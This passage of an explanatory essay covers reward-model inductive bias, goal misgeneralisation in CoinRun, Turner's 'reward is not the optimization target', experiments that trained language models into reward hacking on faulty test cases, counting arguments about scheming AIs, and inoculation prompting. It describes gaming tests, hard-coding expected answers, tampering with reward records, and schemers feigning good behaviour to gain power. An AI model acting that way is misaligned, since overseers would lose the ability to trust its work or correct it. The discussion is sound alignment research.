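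Testing the reward model on random runs would rarely reveal the mistake, because only one run in 1,024 contains it. Alice would notice it much sooner if she judged the trained robot's runs. Early and colleagues suggest alternating in this way between training the reward model and training the agent.

### Two nearly identical reward models

Details of a reward model's design can change its inductive bias considerably. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of reward model that differ only in how they score a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$. Both start from the same language model and learn from the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

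An explicit reward model takes the list of numbers $h_{x,y}$ with which the language model represents the prompt and reply internally, and computes a weighted sum:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y}\rangle.$$

An implicit reward model uses the probability that the language model gives to the reply, compared with its probability before training:

$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

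With $\beta = 0.1$, a reply that has become twice as likely scores about 0.07. Raising a reply's score means raising its probability, so training an implicit reward model also trains the language model to write preferred replies. This is the idea behind direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four replies that agreed, which counted as better, and four that disagreed. Both kinds learned to rank these replies perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have given 50%, so the implicit models had learned nearly the opposite preference for the new wordings.

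Suppose Alice prefers "Yes" to "No", and her comparisons never include "Sure" or "Nope". After training, an explicit model gives higher scores to replies whose internal representations are closer to that of "Yes" than to that of "No", and "Sure" is probably one of them. An implicit model makes "Yes" more likely and "No" less likely, but this doesn't change how likely "Sure" is relative to "Nope". Razin and colleagues prove that if the internal representations stay fixed and each reply is a single token (a word or part of a word), an implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%. In longer replies, making one wording more likely can make alternatives in the same place less likely, so a paraphrase of a good reply may score lower.

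In a larger experiment, they used six language models with one to eight billion parameters and let training change the models' internal representations. The table shows average accuracy.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples of the same kind | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | Paraphrased and translated replies | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62% | 72% |
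| Maths | New examples of the same kind | 97% | 97% |
| Maths | Maths from another dataset, with different wording | 99% | 52% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

The implicit models did worse when the wording changed, but those trained on chat did better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for the advantage on maths and code to future work. Alice supplies the same comparisons in both columns, so they can't explain why only one kind of model generalises to paraphrases.

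### Why train through a reward model at all?

DPO trains a language model directly on comparisons, whereas reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a reward model on them. This extra step can't add any information about what people prefer, because the reward model is trained only on those comparisons, and it is the reward model that scores the new replies the language model generates during training.

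Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning on a reward model produces the same policy as fitting the policy directly to people's preferences. Suppose Alice prefers reply A to reply B 73% of the time. A reward model fits this by scoring A one point higher than B. If reinforcement learning then maximises the score plus a standard bonus for randomness, the best policy gives A 73% of the time. Fitting the policy directly to her choices also gives 73%. The general proof requires perfect optimisation and reward models that can represent exactly the same preferences as the policies.

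In practice, training a reward model first helps. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise online posts, comparing this two-stage method with DPO applied directly to the same comparisons, from the same starting model. For the two-stage method, they generated 25 summaries of each post, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and applied DPO to those pairs. The two-stage method produced clearly better summaries, as judged by another language model, GPT-4o. It also improved a model that had already been trained on the same comparisons with DPO.

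They then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the amount of training data made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that extra generated summaries simply made optimisation easier. The reward model also still improved the DPO-trained policy when all the comparisons came from a single language model, so better use of varied data doesn't seem to explain the improvement either.

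The surviving explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing a good one. Swamy and colleagues illustrate this with a maze. A reward model needs to learn only that a good path reaches the exit without going through a wall, while a policy needs to learn which way to turn in every cell. If training tends to find simple functions, the reward model will learn its rule from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning can then use it to train a policy to make the right turns. The two-stage method therefore searches only the policies that are best for some simple reward function, while direct training searches all policies. As a result, the two methods select different preferences from the many that fit the same data.

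If this explanation is right, the advantage should vanish when judging is as complicated as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, which take almost no planning to write, the two-stage method gained at most about one percentage point. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. To score summaries this way, a reward model must have learned the reference summary, and a model that has learned it can write it out. The two-stage method gained nothing in this test.

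Razin and colleagues accept that this may explain why the two methods produce different language models, but deny that it explains why implicit reward models are less accurate. They trained both kinds to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models reached 99.3% accuracy on new networks, slightly better than the explicit models' 98.0%, though they could not produce a single correct route. An implicit model can recognise a good answer by making it a few times more likely than it was before training, so an answer that started with a probability of one in a billion remains extremely rare.

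Reliance on exact wording could also explain part of what Swamy and colleagues found. A learner that attends to exact words would have no disadvantage under ROUGE-L, which rewards them, or in the network experiment, where the routes have no paraphrases. The experiments so far don't distinguish between the two explanations, and both may be right.

With enough comparisons, the two-stage method should lose its advantage, because the data alone would determine what to write in every situation. Swamy and colleagues tested this by training on different fractions of their data. The two-stage method stayed 10 to 12 percentage points ahead at every fraction, and they infer that even the full set of comparisons was far too small to determine the policy without the learner's bias.

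## Will a policy trained on the right reward pursue the right goal?

Suppose Alice's reward function gives the right reward for every trajectory that occurs in training, and the robot learns to collect nearly all of it. If training covers 900 of 1,000 states and the robot has four actions, about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies behave identically in training and differ only in the other 100 states. As with the trajectories Alice left unmarked, her data doesn't distinguish between them.

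Most of those policies would do something senseless in the other 100 states. A robot that has learned to fetch coffee at nine, rather than on request, instead does the wrong thing competently. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or acts at random. It also differs from exploiting a badly written reward function, because an agent that does so scores well on its training reward, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly.

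### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues demonstrated the problem in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Every level had a new layout, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising moves.

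The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. "Move right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned something closer to "move right".

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a follow-up experiment in which a normally trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

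When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it, and more randomness helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which training with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. In the follow-up, another agent first explored 50 levels with moved coins, without receiving any information about reward, and then got the coin in 71.70% of new levels.

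Adding a little variety to the training environment doesn't always prevent a policy from learning the wrong goal. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large, even though the corner was by then an unreliable guide to the cheese.

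Another maze had no such shortcut. The agent learned to find a yellow line that could be anywhere, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward did not favour colour over shape, so this preference comes from the inductive bias of the network and the training method.

An agent can also learn to pursue something that was only a means to the reward. In a third game, the agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it tried to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

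### Which goal did the agent learn?

The agents in these experiments had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated the return that would follow. Training used the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. In CoinRun, these estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The actor kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there, even though the critic's estimate was typically highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to associate the wall with high return, although both were trained on the same correct rewards.

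It's harder to say what it means for such an agent to have a goal, since any behaviour maximises some reward function. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$. One treats the system as an agent that pursues some reward function $R$, and the other treats it as a device that simply follows some policy $d$:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

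Here $\eta_{\text{agt}}$ is the prior over reward functions and $\eta_{\text{dev}}$ is the prior over policies. A policy shows goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average.

Langosco and colleagues tested the definition in a small grid, allowing only reward functions of the form "reach this particular square". When a policy kept going to the goal's old position, the calculation gave a probability of over 99.9% that it was an agent. When a policy had memorised one path and got stuck after starting somewhere else, the probability was about 7%. The test works because the list of possible goals is so short. They acknowledge that a useful list is hard to define for a more complicated environment, and that the sums quickly become too large to compute.

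### Does a policy seek reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues against expecting a policy trained on reward to seek reward itself. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. Suppose a computer in the office records the coffee robot's rewards. If the robot were a reward optimizer and could reach the keyboard, it would type in a high number and leave the coffee machine alone.

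Turner's view is that reward reinforces whatever computations led to it. REINFORCE, one of the methods his essay covers, shows how this works. After a run with return $G$, it changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ for each action $a$ taken in state $s$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size. The gradient points towards parameters that make the action more likely, and the return determines how far to go. Suppose a simple policy has one adjustable score for each of two actions, and starts with a 50% chance of going to the coffee machine. With a step size of 0.4, one run with a return of 1 raises that chance to about 60%, and a run with a return of 0 leaves it unchanged.

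The policy doesn't need to receive $G$ as an input or represent it. If the robot never touches the computer during training, no update makes typing more likely, however much reward typing would have brought. An optimal policy for the reward signal would tamper with the record, but this robot may never learn to do so.

Langosco and colleagues compare this kind of gap to human evolution. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but most people care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

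The first of two main replies is that some systems represent reward explicitly and choose actions by predicting it. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports that the writer Gwern made this objection to Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A planning robot could predict that typing at the computer will produce a high reward and do it at the first chance, without earlier reinforcement. Turner added a note in 2023 that his essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the environment.

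This reply is clearly right about a planner that has an accurate prediction of its reward signal. But a planner usually has to learn that prediction, and the prediction can generalise badly too. If a planner used the CoinRun critic to compare its options, it would go to the wall and stay there, getting neither the coin nor any reward.

The other reply is that broad enough training might select for reward-seeking. Suppose a developer trains one model on thousands of tasks, each with its own grader. Working out what the grader rewards and doing that would help with every task, not just the few where moving right helps. Varied training would then favour reward-seeking for the same reason that moving the coin favoured coin-seeking.

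However, "do what the task asks" would also help with every task. If the graders never make mistakes, it earns as much as seeking reward, and inductive bias determines which of the two the policy learns. If a grader can be fooled, seeking reward earns more. So this reply is stronger when the reward is sometimes wrong than when it is always right.

Language models sometimes exploit the way people grade them, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. This behavior, called reward hacking, doesn't show which account is correct, because a model might do it because it seeks reward or because training reinforced similar shortcuts. Turner's definition suggests a better test, in which reward and task completion conflict in a way the model never encountered in training.

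### Training on honest answers and getting more cheating

Azarbal and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether a language model could learn to cheat when training reinforced only honest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems together with some test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack. The experiment had four steps:

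1. They told the model to pass the tests even if that required special cases, and had it write out its reasoning before each solution. With this prompt, it produced hacks 28% of the time.
2. They generated ten solutions to each problem, selected solutions that weren't hacks, and filtered out any hacks that remained. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model to reproduce these examples, including the reasoning, but removed the instruction that encouraged hacking. For comparison, they trained another copy with the instruction left in.
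4. They tested both copies on new problems of the same kind, with and without the instruction.

The copy trained with the instruction left in hacked less than the original model, as one would expect after training on honest solutions. The copy trained without the instruction hacked significantly more than the original, even though it was also trained only on honest solutions.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the solutions. This reasoning mentioned the test cases in half of the examples, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as wrong in 20%. In one example, the task was to return the smallest of three numbers. The model considered building a workaround for the incorrect test, decided to implement the correct logic first, and then wrote a correct program. Training on this example reinforces writing the correct program, but also reinforces thinking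 about workarounds that nobody asked for.

Azarbal and colleagues also considered subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that doesn't appear to express it. This works best between models with the same origin, so the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the examples from GPT-4o-mini. After training, GPT-4o hacked more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more when trained without the instruction than with it, so subliminal learning can't explain the whole effect.

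They also checked the training solutions for hacks. A language model graded the solutions first, and the researchers then read many of the examples and removed two or three hacks it had missed. They had seen the same effect earlier in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

The experiment gives some support to Turner, who suggested the idea behind it. If the models had simply learned to produce whatever training selected for, they should have hacked less. But they were trained by supervised learning on selected examples, with no reward signal they could have learned to seek, so the result is weak evidence about what broad reinforcement learning would produce.

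It also supports a narrower claim than "training reinforces the reasons for an action". The models learned to reproduce text about the tests, so it isn't surprising that they later wrote about the tests more. One reader pointed out that an update makes the trained text more likely in whatever way is easiest, which may not be by strengthening the computation that produced it. Training on the programs alone, without the written reasoning, would help to distinguish these claims.

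Azarbal and colleagues stress that their training and test problems came from the same distribution, unlike the levels in CoinRun. A reader of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* objected that filtering out the hacks itself changes the distribution, because the model can still produce hacks when it is tested. The prompt also changed between generating the examples and training on them. Azarbal and colleagues say that this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today, and that faulty grading is a more likely explanation.

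The labels were perfect only for the final programs. A history-based reward could also have scored the reasoning and penalised the examples that considered a workaround. Many safety researchers advise against training on such a penalty, because the model might learn to hide its reasoning rather than change it.

### How many goals fit the training?

If experiments can't yet tell us which goal a more capable system will learn, could we estimate it by counting the goals that fit its training? Joe Carlsmith sets out an argument of this kind in a report called *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. The strict version of the argument goes like this:

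1. A system that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal and still get high reward, because behaving well in training serves its plan.
3. So there are more schemers than non-schemers that get high reward, and other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith himself finds a looser version more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a system to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training avoids them.

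*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replies that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that fit all 992 examples has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these functions give wrong answers to nearly every other problem. If training picked one at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems, but it learned to solve them.

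Training can also reach solutions that generalise badly. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on new examples. These networks were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance elsewhere. Their parameters were often close to those of networks that generalised well, yet ordinary training did not produce the bad ones.

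Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

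- If we choose the two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the probability is 1/2.
- If we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

The answer for a "random" chord depends on how we draw the chord. Similarly, we can't infer how often training produces a harmful goal from the share of goals that are harmful. The essay compares this with biology. Perhaps only a tiny share of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but legs are common because evolution doesn't choose sequences at random.

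### Counting settings instead of functions

Defenders of counting arguments reply that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings rather than functions. Training adjusts a network's parameters, and many settings can produce the same function. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues that simpler functions have more settings, because a short description leaves more of the network free to vary.

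Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of memory. A general rule for addition takes up 200 bits, and the other 800 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰⁰ settings implement the rule. A table of the training answers takes up 700 bits, and the other 300 determine what the program does with new problems. Programs with the table can compute many more functions, but only 2³⁰⁰ settings contain it. A setting chosen at random from those that fit the training data is therefore about 2⁵⁰⁰ times more likely to add correctly than to use the table. When the argument counts settings instead of functions, it no longer implies that networks will only memorise.

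A policy trained on the right reward may still learn the wrong goal. Suppose a capable system has a general planner and a 50-bit slot that specifies its goal. If the planner infers that behaving well in training will help it achieve almost any goal, nearly all of the 2⁵⁰ possible goals earn full reward, and only a few of them are what Alice wants. A reader who defends the counting argument against Belrose and Pope says that counting and simplicity are two forms of the same argument, because "pursue some goal" is a shorter specification than "pursue this goal".

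This version assumes the system has something like a slot for a goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce one, because a system that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that is useless for the goals it faces. They expect it to learn many rules of thumb that apply in different contexts, and regard "goal" as a label people use to summarise the resulting behaviour. On this view, there is no separate list of goals to count. In CoinRun, the actor and critic learned different proxies, which fits this account fairly well, but a game-playing network from 2021 is weak evidence about systems that make long-term plans.

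Scheming also requires the system to understand its situation and act on a plan throughout training. If it can't, a wrong goal will lead to wrong behaviour as soon as training covers a case where that goal and the right one differ. One reader cites CoinRun as evidence against general pessimism about goals. Countless strange policies would have fitted the 2% of levels with randomly placed coins without seeking coins elsewhere, but the agent learned to seek coins. The defender agrees that counting arguments provide little evidence if scheming is ruled out for other reasons, and says the CoinRun agents were far from capable of it.

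Each side therefore needs a claim about inductive bias, which does not follow from the number of goals alone. Defenders assume that training favours a general planner whose goal could be nearly anything. Belrose and Pope say that networks favour functions for which a small change in input makes only a small change in output, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when a subtle cue suggests that it could escape. They also argue that scheming requires chains of if-then reasoning, which would be hard to implement in a network that works like a collection of shallower ones.

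### Measuring the bias

In principle, we can find out how much of a network's parameter space produces a given behaviour. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained network and estimate the size of the surrounding region in which networks behave similarly. They call this the local volume, $V$, and its negative logarithm measures the network's information content:

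$$I = -\log_2 V.$$

If random parameters have a one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of landing in the region, the network contains 1,000 bits of information. That chance is far too small to measure by drawing networks at random. An earlier method estimated it quickly but often gave only a lower bound. Scherlis and Belrose improved that bound by using gradient information to decide where to sample. They found that the information content of language models increases during training, as expected of a measure of complexity.

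Their results fit what they call the volume hypothesis, which holds that networks generalise well mainly because simple functions take up more of the parameter space and training tends to land in larger regions. This is close to what defenders of counting arguments say about parameter settings, although Belrose had rejected counting arguments a year earlier. Measuring volume doesn't require assuming that all functions are equally likely, but it doesn't show how closely training follows volume.

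*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) treats large volume as a consequence of a bias towards simplicity rather than a separate explanation. It cites work from 2019 in which the probability that random parameters produce a given function varied by orders of magnitude and fell roughly exponentially with the length of the function's description. It also points out that "generalising well" depends on the cases that come later and what somebody wants in them, not only on the training data. In CoinRun, "move right" and "get the coin" both generalise perfectly to new levels with the coin at the end.

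To apply these methods to the dispute over goals, we would have to compare the total volume of networks that seek the coin with the total volume of those that move right, because a local volume covers only the region around one trained network and other regions may produce the same behaviour. The choice of test cases matters even more, since an estimate that compares behaviour only on the training levels counts both kinds of network together. To separate them, the researcher has to include levels where the coin is somewhere else. For a schemer, the test cases would have to include a situation in which it would stop behaving well.

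## Does framing matter if every framing can be written as a reward?

When several goals fit the training data equally well, a designer can add cases that separate them, such as levels with the coin moved. She can also change the framing, which is the form in which she gives the learner the goal. The framing could be a score on outcomes, a limit on actions, a written principle or the wording of a training prompt. A history-based reward can copy many of these forms, which raises the question of whether the choice between them matters.

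### Three ways to ask for kept promises

The coffee robot has promised Ann a cup at three o'clock, and Alice wants it to keep its promises. She could put this to the robot in three forms:

- A penalty on outcomes: the robot loses 1 point for every promise that anyone in the building breaks.
- A limit on the robot's own present actions: it must not break one of its promises if some available action would break none.
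- A written principle with a reason: "Keep your promises, because people make plans around them."

Just before three, five couriers get stuck behind a jammed door, and each has promised someone a parcel at three. The robot can hold the door open for them, but then it will break its promise to Ann. Under the penalty, the robot loses 1 point if it helps the couriers and 5 if it goes to Ann, so it should help the couriers, whereas under the limit it must go to Ann.

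A history-based reward can express the same limit, because the history records what the robot has promised. The reward is −1 each time the robot breaks a promise when another action would have broken none, and 0 otherwise. A robot that always respects the limit earns 0, the highest possible return, so the best policies are the ones that respect it in every situation they reach.

A simple penalty on the robot's own broken promises wouldn't do this. If going to Ann drains the battery and makes the robot miss five later promises, the simple penalty is lower if the robot lets Ann down. The reward that copies the limit doesn't penalise the five later failures, because by then no action could prevent them. But even this reward copies the limit only for the best policies. Among policies that violate the limit, it ranks one violation above five at the same point in a run, which Alice's limit doesn't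 do.

On an ordinary day, the robot has made one promise and can easily keep it, so all three forms lead to the same action. They come apart in less ordinary situations. (The table assumes that the first two forms count any undelivered cup as a broken promise.)

| Situation | Penalty on all broken promises | Limit on present actions | Principle with a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking one promise would prevent five by other people | Break it | Keep it | Unclear |
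| Ben asks for a promise that the robot can't keep | Refuse | Promise or refuse | Refuse |
| Ann has gone home and no longer wants coffee | Deliver it anyway | Deliver it anyway | Skip it |

The principle is unclear about the couriers because the word "your" favours Ann, while the reason also applies to the five people waiting for parcels.

If Alice shows the robot fifty ordinary deliveries, all three forms fit every delivery. A learner whose input includes a running count of broken promises in the building may learn the penalty. A learner that sees only a list of its own promises may learn something closer to the limit. A language model that reads the principle may draw on what it has learned about promises from other texts. We could write a history-based reward for each learner afterwards, but the three rewards would differ.

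### Can every moral theory become a ranking of outcomes?

Moral philosophers have a similar debate about consequentialism, the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has a better outcome. To "consequentialise" a rival theory is to find a ranking of outcomes on which the same acts are right. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) quotes a recipe James Dreier published in 1993, which is to take the features of an action that the theory considers relevant and build them into the consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. If the ban is absolute, avoiding that consequence takes priority over everything else.

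The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives an example much like the couriers. Most people think Abe shouldn't break a promise even to stop Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. But two broken promises are worse than one, other things being equal, so a shared ranking would put the outcome in which Abe breaks his promise above the one in which Bert and Carl break theirs. The usual solution is to give each person a separate ranking, with the order of these two outcomes reversed in Abe's.

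A reward function already belongs to one agent, so a robot's designer can skip this step. Absolute bans are harder to write as rewards. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder (2017) describes how one might rewrite an absolute ban on lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. An ordinary reward can't assign infinite disvalue, for the same reason it can't express Alice's refusal to accept any risk of injury.

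A more general method, the Footian Procedure (named after the philosopher Philippa Foot), ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. This is much like the indicator reward for a policy.

Brown argues that some theories still resist. On his definition, a theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of possible worlds such that the right acts in any situation are those with the top-ranked outcomes. He proves that this requires three things:

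- Anyone who faces the same options has the same right acts.
- Every situation has at least one right act.
- If option x is right and option y is wrong in one situation, y is never right in another situation where x is available.

Abe's case violates the first condition. A theory with absolute prohibitions can violate the second, because someone may be unable to avoid breaking one of two prohibitions. Theories that require only a good enough outcome can violate the third. For example, a theory might permit any option with at least 80% of the best available total well-being. If the options are worth 100, 80 and 120, the theory permits 100 and forbids 80. If we replace 120 with 60, it permits both 100 and 80. A fixed ranking can't produce both verdicts, because 100 would have to rank above 80 in the first case and equal to it in the second.

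These limits apply only partly to rewards for a robot. The first doesn't matter if each robot has its own reward function. The third doesn't apply if the history records which options were available, because the reward can then penalise any choice worth less than 80% of the best one. The second still applies, because some policy always has the highest value in a finite environment with discounting, so no reward function can make every policy unacceptable.

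Brown considers similar escapes and rejects them. If Abe and Bert have separate rankings, the way we compare an outcome for Abe with an outcome for Bert doesn't affect anyone's choices. Many combined rankings then fit the theory equally well, so there is no single "good" that everyone should maximise. This matters to a philosopher who wants to say what goodness is, but a robot's designer can ignore it, just as she can ignore the fact that doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

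Brown thinks it is good for consequentialism that it cannot absorb every rival view, because if it could, it would have no content of its own. The claim that a twitching robot maximises some reward lacks content for the same reason, since any behaviour maximises some reward.

### Does the rewriting explain anything?

Dreier's *In Defense of Consequentializing* accepts that a theory and its rewritten version are the same view in different notation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his position by comparing them to "100 degrees Celsius" and "212 degrees Fahrenheit". Both refer to the same temperature, so it makes no sense to ask which one really makes water boil. Likewise, on his view, if two theories agree about every possible act, their supporters have no real disagreement.

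Critics reply that theories can agree about which acts are wrong and disagree about why. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued in the early twentieth century that broken promises are bad only because it is wrong to break a promise, so a ranking that starts with the badness gets the explanation backwards. Christopher Howard makes a related objection using a case in which a mafia will kill five strangers unless you kill a sixth. He argues that the reason not to kill is the value of the person you would be using, while the rewritten theory appeals to your preference for not being the one who kills. A defender can answer that respect for the victim is the reason you should prefer the outcome in which you don't kill, so the explanation includes both the ranking and the victim's value.

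Rewriting also works in other directions. We could turn utilitarianism into a form of Kantianism by assuming that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the most pleasure. So being able to rewrite a theory in terms of outcomes is no evidence that outcomes are what matters.

Explanations are useful to Alice because they help with cases nobody has judged yet. If she knows that promises matter because people plan around them, she can work out that the robot needn't bring coffee to an empty desk. The Footian Procedure can't help her there, because it needs a verdict on each case before it can rank the outcomes.

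Some philosophers rewrite theories for practical reasons, without claiming to explain anything. Seth Lazar does this to apply decision theory, the mathematics of choice under uncertainty, to a theory that isn't consequentialist. But verdicts about outcomes that are sure to happen don't determine the numbers he needs, just as the order of on-time, late and spilled coffee didn't determine whether the hasty or the cautious policy was better. Two rewritings can give the same verdict in every case without risk and different verdicts when chance is involved.

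### Same meaning, different form

In Abel and Ho's comparison between goals and sentences, two forms of a goal have the same meaning if they rank policies in the same order, much as "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" describe the same event. Rewards with and without potential-based shaping, for example, rank policies in the same order.

Forms with the same meaning can still differ in how useful they are. One of Abel and Ho's examples is a person who wants to eat out less, and who could instead aim to cook at home more. The second form may be a better starting point for a plan, because it is easier to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid. (The two goals are only roughly equivalent, since one can also eat out less by skipping dinner.)

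Alice's limit has a similar advantage over her penalty. To respect the limit, the robot has to check what each action would do to its own promises, but to minimise broken promises in the whole building, it also has to predict what everyone else will do.

Forms also differ in how easily we can combine them. Abel and Ho describe a rat that knows the best route to a big cheese by way of a small blue one, and the best route by way of a small pink one. If the rat averages the two routes, it may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If it first combines the goals and then plans, it can collect all three, so combining behaviours can't replace combining goals. Abel and Ho cite work by Tasse and colleagues in which a designer can join certain goals with "and", "or" and "not".

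Two limits are easy to combine, because the robot may take any action that satisfies both, though there may be no such action. To combine two penalties, Alice has to decide how many broken promises are as bad as one scuffed wall.

Abel and Ho also list goal languages by what they can express and what they make easier. In their list, distributional reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns the whole spread of possible returns instead of only the average, has the same expressivity as an ordinary Markov reward but helps with generalisation. They describe generalisation, composition and efficient learning as plausible but speculative advantages of some forms over others, and report no new experiments.

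### Would enough data make the form irrelevant?

Someone who thinks framing is only notation can accept that some forms are more convenient but deny that they ultimately lead to different behaviour. If two forms rank all policies the same way, a perfect planner acts equally well on either. If they don't, they express different goals, and data can distinguish them. For instance, if one promise in a hundred involves a conflict like the couriers', the chance that 500 random examples include no such conflict is under 1%. A single correctly labelled conflict is enough to tell the penalty from the limit. Moving the coin in a few CoinRun levels worked in much the same way.

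This is a good argument when the deciding cases are fairly common and somebody knows the right answer to them. If only one promise in a million involves a conflict, 100,000 examples have about a 90% chance of including none. Alice may also not have decided what the robot should do about the couriers, in which case she can't label those examples. If the learner has to extrapolate, the form she chooses can determine what the robot does in such cases before she has thought about them.

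### Keeping the answers and changing the instruction

In October 2025, two research groups published experiments on whether the wording of a prompt changes what a language model learns from the same answers. Both tested the same idea, which they called inoculation prompting. The training answers show a trait the developer doesn't want. The developer leaves the answers unchanged, adds an instruction to the prompt asking for the trait, trains the model on the result, and removes the instruction when the model goes into use.

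Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model also used Spanish and capitals in general conversation. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capital letters instead, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. In a second experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained without an instruction used Spanish about 60% of the time, but a model trained with the Spanish instruction on the Spanish half reliably answered in French.

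They also tested emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful more broadly. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the broad harm, and the model still learned the narrow habit. The same sentence worked for three datasets, including one that contained only odd tastes in art and music.

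In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can still learn something useful from flawed examples. In one experiment, they trained Qwen 2 7B on solutions to programming problems that all cheated by writing the expected answer to the visible test into the code. When the training prompts asked for code that works only on that test, the trained model wrote more correct solutions and cheated less than a model trained without that request. With two of the four wordings they tried, it did better than before training. It could still learn from the cheating solutions how to follow instructions and write valid Python.

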